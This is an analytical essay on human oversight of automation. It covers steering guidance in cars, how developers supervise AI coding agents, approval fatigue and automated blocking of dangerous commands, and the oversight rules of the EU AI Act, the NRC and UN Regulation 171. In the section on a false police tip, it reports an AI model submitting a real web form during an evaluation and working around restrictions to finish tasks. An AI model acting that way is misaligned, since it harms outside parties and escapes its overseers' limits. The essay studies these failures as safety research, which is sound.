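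Steering guidance can change how people drive even while it works. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman and colleagues found that continuous guidance raised drivers' average speed by about 7 kilometres per hour. Speed did not rise significantly when the guidance weakened at high speed or acted only on larger errors. These results support both De Winter's claim that shared control causes behavioural adaptation and Abbink's reply that designers can counter it.

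The evidence on skill is less direct. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) taught people to drive a racing car, and those with constant haptic help learned no more than those who taught themselves. People whose help faded as they trained kept more of the skill. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019) reports that people who trained with assistance did better a week later than people who had practised alone. That system rejected some of the learner's actions and adjusted its help to the learner's performance. Help that leaves the learner something to do therefore seems safer for learning than constant help.

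In a 1958 experiment on how well people keep a skill they have learned, Robert Ammons and colleagues had people practise keeping a model aeroplane on target, then tested them again one or two years later. The participants were worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. Someone returning to ordinary driving may have time to recover like this, but a driver in an emergency may have only seconds. Nobody has shown whether years of shared steering would preserve skill better than years of trading control.

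### Choosing by task and time

Petermeijer's resolution, that sharing suits moderately complex surroundings and trading suits simpler ones, is a hypothesis rather than a result. Petermeijer also expects people to need full manual control in the most complex settings, such as crowded city centres. The experiments fit a division based on how much time the person has:

| Time to respond | Form with the most support | Condition |
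|---|---|---|
| About a second or less | The machine acts alone | It can recognise the emergency reliably |
| A few seconds, perhaps with no warning | Shared control | The person is already responsible for correcting the machine |
| Ten seconds or more | Traded control | The machine recognises its limits and can stop safely if nobody responds |

The evidence for sharing in the middle row is moderate. George and colleagues found that sharing gave larger safety margins, but in the Michigan study the haptic wheel and the autopilot did equally well when one partner missed an obstacle. The case for trading in the last row depends partly on the freedom it gives the driver. Mercedes-Benz's first level 3 system, announced in 2021, was limited to 60 kilometres per hour on certain motorways so that it could give the driver ten seconds' warning.

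When mistakes are less urgent, the choice may depend mostly on preference. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control with switching between control modes for people steering a telepresence robot to move around a distant place. The two methods did not differ significantly in efficiency or effort, even when people had a second task. People who preferred switching felt more in charge, while those who preferred sharing found it easier, so a designer could reasonably offer both.

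A long trial on real roads would supply the missing evidence. Researchers would randomly assign drivers to shared or traded control for at least several months, in cars with identical automation. They would record speed, attention and corrections throughout. At the end, each driver would face one unexpected failure on a test track and then drive without any help, which would reveal any after-effects or lost skill.

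Such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose 28% of drivers using traded control crashed in the final test, as in Trent Victor's experiments, and shared control halved that rate. Researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to include drivers who switched the shared steering off in the results, since excluding them would make shared control look safer than it is in everyday use.

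## Does supervisory control theory fit AI agents that plan their own work?

Many programmers now give jobs to AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They set a goal, watch the agent from time to time and correct the result, which sounds a lot like supervisory control. However, a programmer may see nothing for an hour and then receive 600 lines of new code, while a driver who shares the steering with a car can feel the car's next move through the wheel.

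A boiler's controller only carries out a specified instruction, whereas an agent chooses its own means. If a programmer tells an agent to make a web page load faster, it may compress the pictures, rewrite the database or delete the feature that slowed the page down. The agent's result is also harder to check. A boiler's operator can glance at a gauge, but the programmer has to read the code, run tests and try the page, and may still miss a security hole the change created.

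### From five functions to seven stages

To find out how people supervise such agents, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers. Each brought a task from their own project and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud. They then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents. Park and colleagues started from Sheridan's five functions (planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning) and revised them until they fitted all 19 developers. The result has seven stages:

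| Stage | What the developer does | What changed from Sheridan's list |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and tests of success | The written plan is also the first instruction |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Little |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Now a separate stage |
| Review | Reads the code, runs tests and tries the result | Used to be part of monitoring |
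| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Now covers only corrections |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Used to be part of intervening |
| Update assets | Adds lessons to files and tools for later jobs | Used to be learning by the supervisor |

The first round of instructing became part of planning because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language, without anyone translating it into set points. Review became a separate stage because a plan never captures everything the developer wants. One developer explained that the agent guesses at whatever the plan leaves out, and that these guesses can be seen only in the finished work.

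If the developer finds a problem during review, they either teach the agent, which then goes back to work, or fix the code by hand and review it again. If they see during monitoring that the whole approach is wrong, they stop the agent and make a new plan.

This departs less from the older theory than it may seem, because operators of remote arms also waited for a movement to finish and then checked it. The main difference is that their checks took seconds, while a developer's review can take longer than the agent's work. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and its developer needs 20 minutes to review the result. By the usual fan-out formula, one developer can keep (30 + 20) ÷ 20 = 2.5 agents busy. If a new model does the same job in 10 minutes, the number drops to 1.5. The developer can review only three jobs an hour in either case, so a fully occupied developer won't finish more jobs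 with a faster agent unless reviewing gets faster too.

Park and colleagues showed the developers Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. The tasks were also short enough to finish in one sitting, so the stages may be a worse fit for a project that lasts months.

### Three ways to supervise less

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 discussions among developers on Reddit, with nearly 13,000 comments. Developers described three ways to limit the work of supervising:

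- **Putting more effort into the plan.** Developers list the files the agent may change, what it must not do and the test that will show it has finished. Some have a second AI model criticise the plan until both models agree. With a good plan, they feel able to wait instead of monitoring.
- **Giving some of the supervision to other agents.** One agent writes the code, and another reviews it and sends it back for correction. Developers also use hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. An agent may ignore a written rule, but a hook runs regardless.
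- **Turning repeated corrections into files and tools.** One developer has the agent record each of its mistakes in a file. Another got tired of writing the same review comments and built a program that checks for those problems automatically.

The second strategy works better the less the reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose a reviewing agent misses 20% of faults and the developer misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 6% of faults get past both, but if the developer misses every fault the agent misses, 20% do. This is a good reason to use a reviewing agent from a different company, as some developers do, although two companies' models may still miss the same faults.

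Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of these strategies reduces errors. They also chose the discussions with the most material on supervision, so the developers in them may think about supervision more than most developers do.

### Autonomy levels based on the person's role

Designers also have to decide how much an agent may do before it involves anyone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

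| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests an action and waits | Direct the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
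| 5 | Observer | Does the whole job alone | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent that is asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 2, the agent might read and summarise articles while the user analyses the data. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources and data itself, and asks the user only for things like a login or approval of the report's format. Because the agent is equally capable in both cases, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

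*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But like the driving levels, these levels use a single number to describe a mixture of jobs. A developer in Park and colleagues' study might be a collaborator during planning and little more than an observer while the agent runs. Designers can instead give each kind of action its own level, as in the four-stage model. An agent might read files at level 5, edit them at level 4 and publish only when the user tells it to.

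Giving someone a role also doesn't ensure that they can perform it. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping".

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. When Claude Code presented a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

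A 97% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would catch a harmful one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones:

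| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If Anthropic had used both, they would have caught 89.6% together. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where auto mode failed.

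They also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the older finding that people check a system less when it is usually right. But testers who click through requests without reading them reach 50 requests sooner, so some of the drop may reflect which testers got that far.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode can resist malicious instructions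 hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. If the check in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an unusual situation without having followed the events that led to it, much like a driver who suddenly has to take over from an automated car.

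### How often people step in

Many users had stopped approving every step before Anthropic changed the default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

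Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes users shifting from checking each action to letting the agent proceed and interrupting when something seems unusual. In the terms used for other machines, they moved from approving to monitoring and intervening.

The rise in interruptions may mean that experienced users stay alert, but it may also result from their use of automatic approval. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn on automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users paid less attention. To find out whether experienced users stay alert, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions they failed to interrupt.

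*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that, on the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. As with robotaxis, much of the supervision therefore depends on the agent recognising when it needs help.

People have since let agents run longer. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

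### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

If people rarely step in, they may also become less able to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents:

1. An overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, understand the work well enough to judge it and stay willing to question it.
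2. Agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so people start to rely on shortcuts.
3. Because the agent does the work, people get less practice at the skills they need to judge it.
4. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents whose mistakes are harder to spot.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and its evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others:

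| Claim | Evidence from older automation and chatbots | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| People stop checking closely | Many experiments on complacency and on accepting wrong advice | Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, and research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| People lose track of the work | Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem | Developers' descriptions of feeling distant from code they have to review |
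| People lose skills | Research on deskilling, and signs of weaker critical thinking among users of AI | Mostly personal accounts |
| Training on approvals makes oversight harder | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them | None yet, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possible risk |

Some of the evidence is also only loosely related to oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. This does not show that they had become worse at finding mistakes in an essay, let alone in an agent's work.

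The testers' decline over one session isn't evidence of lost skill either, because a break might reverse it. Skill loss would take months, and researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly to detect it. The question matters because Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

Most of the research on lost skills concerns people who no longer do the work themselves, so the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" is also partly wrong about the cause. People who approve an agent's code without reading it practice neither writing nor reviewing, but they might even learn from the code if they reviewed it carefully. If so, designers should try to preserve careful review as well as reduce the number of requests.

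Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. Reviewers can write down their own view before they see the agent's, work regularly without AI, and take turns at long reviewing jobs. Managers can stop rewarding people for the amount of work they approve. An organisation can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a team catches 24 of 30, its true catch rate is probably between about 63% and 90%, so even a modest number of planted errors can reveal a serious problem. Before the code goes into use, the organisation has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

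One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This makes the user's job harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

If thinner oversight were already letting in many more serious mistakes, the effect might be visible at a company that relies heavily on agents. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to the shared code.

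The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not determine how much of it came from AI. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

Reviewing changed a great deal over the same period. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half:

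| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

These results count against any claim that quality collapses as soon as people review less. They are weaker evidence against Mitchell and colleagues, because He and colleagues did not test whether reviewers had lost any ability. Reviewers may simply have had too much to read. They still scrutinized AI-written code, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

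The revert rate can also miss a decline in quality, because it depends on people noticing mistakes:

share reverted = share with serious faults × share of those faults that someone notices and reverts.

Suppose 4% of changes have serious faults and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is then 2%, and another 2% of changes leave a serious fault in the code. If 8% of changes had serious faults and developers caught only a quarter of them, the revert rate would still be 2%, but 6% of changes would leave a serious fault in the code. Even if the fault rate and the catch rate stayed the same, doubling the number of changes would double the number of faults.

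Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they checked only the following two weeks, and a security hole or a hard-to-maintain design may not cause trouble for years. They also could not tell whether the fix concerned the same part of the code.

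Human code review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, human reviewers in June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on other changes. The drop in both groups suggests that reviewers were busier in general, but some of the other changes may contain undetected AI-written code.

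### A false tip that went unnoticed

Software teams can often undo a bad change, but an agent with internet access can affect people outside the team. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form and suggested that it might have information about a case.

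The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was sent. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it. The site had classed the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic could not have counted on the recipient's spam filter.

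Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Fortune reported that the company called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

A boiler's controller could not have made this mistake, because it cannot choose a new task. Feng and colleagues' level 5 gives the user only an off switch, which would not have helped because the model had already sent the form. The best time to require a person's approval was just before the model submitted the form. A rule against sending anything to a real site would have been simpler.

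Delay also lets mistakes accumulate:

undetected mistakes = mistakes per day × days until someone checks.

If an agent submits 100 forms a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers who check its log weekly would find the problem after an average of at most 0.7 harmful forms. If they first checked after 81 days, the average would be about eight. Frequent checks therefore limit repeated harm, but they cannot prevent the first mistake.

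### What carries over and what needs new tests

Evidence from agents already supports some of the older findings, while others remain predictions:

| Finding from older automation | How well it applies to agents | What researchers still need to test |
|---|---|---|
| People check too little when a system is usually right | Well, judging by the test with dangerous commands | Whether developers do better on their own projects |
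| One person can supervise only so many machines | Well, if the time for review counts as time spent helping the machine | How much AI reviewers reduce that time without missing more faults |
| Doing the work by hand keeps people better at monitoring | Plausibly, but the experiments involved moving cursors and gauges | Whether regular programming without AI helps people find faults in an agent's code |
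| More automation makes failures harder to handle | Unclear, since researchers still dispute it for older systems | Whether people who only approve plans recover worse than people who help to write them |

Takeover times from driving are among the results that transfer least well to AI agents. A developer who takes over a coding job usually has hours to understand it, while an agent that is about to delete a database may leave no time to intervene. More useful measures for agents are how long a harmful action goes unnoticed and whether anyone can still reverse it.

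Researchers could test the claim about lost skills by randomly assigning developers either to use agents all week or to work one day a week without them. Every month for a year, both groups would review code with planted faults and repair a program without AI. The researchers would need about 290 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 80% and 70% of them. They would need more if each developer reviewed several, because one person's results tend to be similar. An independent team should also inspect a random sample of each group's finished code a year later to find faults that nobody had noticed or reverted.

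## What laws and standards on human oversight require of designers

Anthropic's testers could refuse every dangerous command they saw, yet they approved 86% of them. A law that required only a person with the power to refuse would have allowed this arrangement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring the company that develops a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Designers therefore need to know what "effectively" means and how to check for it.

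### What Article 14 requires

The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine among the areas the Act covers. Most coding agents are not on the list, and cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 does not apply directly to either.

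The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops the system, and a deployer, which uses it. For example, a software company may provide a program that ranks job applicants, and an employer may deploy it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

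The provider must also supply the system in a form that gives its overseers five abilities. The table applies them to the job program and adds weak versions that a provider might try to pass off as compliance:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Good version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | The recruiter notices that the program rejects everyone from one college | A long manual that nobody reads |
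| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | The recruiter regularly sees cases that the program got wrong | A warning on the login screen |
| Interpret its output correctly | The recruiter can see what lowered an applicant's score | A score out of 100 with no explanation |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview a low-ranked applicant without asking permission | An override that takes half an hour of paperwork |
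| Interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state | Applications wait for a person to read them | The program stops, but rejection emails still go out |

The law requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of over-reliance, but people can know about a bias and still have it. In Trent Victor's experiments, for example, some drivers hit the obstacle despite reminders to watch the road. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, goes further in its non-binding guide to Article 14. It recommends that providers include a forced-error mode, which deliberately produces mistakes to test users' judgement and how much they trust the system.

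Overseers also need to know when to press a stop button, so the Act's introductory text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for mechanisms that help them decide "if, when and how to intervene". *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes one such mechanism for a program that writes medication instructions for patients. Automatic checks compare the text with the patient's medication data. If the doses don't match or a safety warning is missing, a person must review the text before the program can release it. Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested the design with users, and the reviewer still has to catch any mistake that the checks miss.

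Deployers also have duties under Article 26. According to VDE, a German engineering association, they must follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures, check that input data suit the purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. An employer can't meet this last duty unless someone on its staff has the authority to switch the program off.

### Two people for one identification

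Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. If they judge independently, both confirm only 1% of the false matches, but at least one rejects 9.75% of the correct ones. If the second reviewer copies the first, the error rates stay at 10% and 5%. The word "separately" therefore matters as much as the number of reviewers. A designer can protect their independence by hiding each reviewer's answer until both have decided.

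The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the second reviewer from some of the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that postponed them came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

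- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The delay gives standards bodies time to say in more detail what compliance involves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on human oversight and other parts of the Act. A provider that follows such a standard can gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities will assume it complies unless they have evidence otherwise.

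The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August 2026 for comment until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes many of the problems that researchers have found in older automation, with clauses on how quickly people must react, overload, testing for over-reliance, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also sorts oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. Continuous monitoring corresponds to monitoring and intervening, and intervention after an alert corresponds to answering requests.

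CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards could skip their final formal vote if the public enquiry was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, providers will get it sooner, but its first version may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. International bodies are also preparing guidance, which DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists as a draft. Following that guidance would not by itself bring a presumption of conformity under the Act.

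### What nuclear reviewers expect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much more specific guidance, because its staff review whether crews can safely run each proposed plant. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) surveyed research on automation to write guidelines for these reviews. They conclude that operators should generally be in charge of automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over. The exception is actions that people can't perform reliably in time, such as an emergency reactor shutdown.

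One guideline from O'Hara and colleagues is that the display should show the automation together with the equipment it controls. A controller can hide a fault such as a boiler leak until it can no longer compensate, and the operators must then quickly find out whether the controller or the boiler has failed. A reviewer can check whether a design follows the guideline by looking at the screen, which is much easier than checking whether an operator "understands" the system.

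The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) covers the whole design process. A company must give a technical reason for assigning each function to people or machines, and must count monitoring the automation and taking over from it as part of the crew's work. For important actions, it must also show that the crew has enough time:

1. Calculate the time available from an analysis of how the plant would behave.
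2. List everything the crew has to do, including diagnosing the fault and choosing a response. The list may rely only on alarms, displays and controls that would still be working.
3. Estimate the time each step takes and how uncertain the estimate is.
4. Add a safety margin and justify its size.

The design passes if

time required + margin ≤ time available.

Suppose a crew has 20 minutes to restore cooling. The work takes 12 minutes and the margin is five, so the design passes with three minutes to spare. If the job also needs a colleague who takes six minutes to arrive, the total rises to 23 minutes and the design fails. The company then has to change the staffing, simplify the task or automate it.

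Besides doing the calculations, the company must test the complete design in a realistic simulator, with participants who represent the plant's real operators and with the smallest crew it intends to use. Nobody who worked on the design may belong to the team that runs the tests. The company must choose the scenarios and the pass-or-fail measures beforehand, and the measures must cover the crew's situation awareness and workload as well as the plant's condition. The NRC does not accept a submission that only promises to develop a detailed test method later.

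These tests are demanding, but they involve few crews. If eight crews all handle a fault correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence limit. The tests are therefore better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones.

The research behind the guidance also has gaps. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they used involved students doing simple tasks. Newer simulator studies by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, compared automation that needed the operator's consent with automation that went ahead unless the operator objected. The second, more automated version sometimes sped up responses but didn't consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios increased it. A company therefore can't justify more automation by assuming it will reduce operators' workload.

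### What carmakers have to show

United Nations Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which are at SAE level 2. In countries that apply it, a carmaker needs approval before selling a car with such a system.

The regulation defines part of the driver's job in terms an inspector can time. At all but very low speeds, the car must tell a driver who looks away for about five seconds to look back at the road. If the driver does not respond, the warnings must become more urgent, and eventually the car must stop itself. Inspectors examine the carmaker's safety analysis and test the car on a track and on public roads. After the car goes on sale, the carmaker must monitor the system's performance and report safety-critical events.

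The rule limits long distractions, but a car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 150 metres in five seconds, so a driver can still miss a sudden hazard. The rule also can't ensure that a driver who is looking at the road will act. The reporting duty may be more useful, because it could show how often drivers fail to correct the car in ordinary use, which simulators cannot.

| Rule | What the designer has to show | How inspectors or designers test it | What remains uncertain |
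|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Overseers can understand, question, override and stop the system | The article sets no test, and the standard is unfinished | How well overseers must perform |
| NRC guidance | Crews can complete important actions in time, with a margin | Simulator trials with operators and pass or fail measures | How crews handle rare failures |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | The car checks the driver's attention and responds when it lapses | Document review, track and road tests, and reports after sale | Whether a driver who looks attentive will act |

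Nuclear reviewers can ask for more partly because they deal with a few similar plants and highly trained crews. Article 14 has to cover everything from exam marking to medical devices, so setting a single reaction time or error rate for all of them would make no sense. But a general law needs detailed standards to support it. Langer and colleagues warn that without them, a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant.

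### Supervisors in name only

Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, published a study of 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can buy a poor system, put an official in charge of checking it and blame the official when the system fails.

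In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term, by analogy with greenwashing, for companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person sees, when they can step in or whether they ever change a decision. Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". A person supervising a robot arm sends commands and sees their effects, whereas a person approving loans may never find out what happened to the applicants. Without that information, they cannot learn from their mistakes as a boiler operator can.

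The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people special rights when an important decision about them is based "solely" on automated processing. This can encourage a company to have an employee approve each result just to avoid the duties that come with those rights. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

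To support their case, Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. This is good evidence against assuming that a person always improves an AI's decisions, but it is weaker evidence against oversight, because a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few disastrous errors. In the Michigan steering experiment, for instance, a driver and a computer together avoided most of the obstacles that one of them could not see.

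A person whose role is nominal may also be blamed when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system over which they had little control. They protect the technology and its maker from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where confusing instruments contributed to the 1979 accident.

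Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the crash in Tempe. The only conviction was that of the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been looking at a phone, so this is not a pure example of misplaced blame. But Uber had decided to use a single operator, disable the emergency braking and delay the alert.

### Conditions for effective oversight

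Sarah Sterz and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in 2024 by setting out what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively. They gave four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or prevent its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** The person can find out enough about the system and the situation to judge what to do.
- **Self-control.** The person is able to carry out their own decision, and is not too tired or distracted.
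- **Fitting intentions.** The person actually wants to reduce the risks.

The conditions help explain why oversight fails and what might fix it. Anthropic's testers had causal power, and the text of each dangerous command was on the screen. Their weaknesses were probably fatigue and having nothing at stake, so a larger "refuse" button would not have helped. The operator in Tempe lacked self-control while watching the phone, and by the last second also lacked causal power because it was too late to stop, so firing an inattentive operator would address only one of these failures.

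This reply answers part of Green's objection. It gives an inspector grounds to reject a supervisor who cannot see or change anything, but it doesn't show that organisations will meet the four conditions, and it leaves open how much of each is enough. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. The four conditions suggest what that evidence should cover.

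Langer and colleagues compare two ways to collect evidence that human oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have had training. Researchers can also run an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and the researchers count how many of its errors the overseers catch. The checklist requires few resources, but oversight can pass it and still not work. The test requires expertise and may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when a checklist leaves doubt. A company should run the test whenever a missed error could kill someone, even if every item on the checklist is met.

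### A worked example: an insulin pump

AESIA's guide describes an imaginary insulin pump whose AI sets the dose from measurements of the patient's blood. AESIA asks what would happen if a fault in the device produced a wrong reading and no doctor checked the dose. This example can be used to turn "able to intervene" into requirements that a company could test. The figures below are illustrative, not medical advice.

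Suppose that nurses at a clinic oversee the pumps remotely. One patient's glucose is 7.0 millimoles per litre, and a faulty sensor reads too high, so the pump gives too much insulin. The patient's glucose falls by 0.05 a minute and becomes too low at 3.9. That seems to leave 62 minutes, but insulin keeps working after the pump stops. If it will lower glucose by another 1.5, someone has to stop the pump before the level drops below 5.4. The time available is therefore

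(7.0 − 5.4) ÷ 0.05 = 32 minutes.

The company can divide this time as the NRC's guidance suggests, allowing 10 minutes for the alarm to sound, 10 for a nurse to open the case, five to decide and one for the pump to stop. That totals 26 minutes and leaves a margin of six.

| Question | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What must be visible? | One screen shows the sensor reading, the latest finger-prick reading, recent doses and the patient's usual doses | Nurses who don't know the patient identify the faulty sensor within five minutes |
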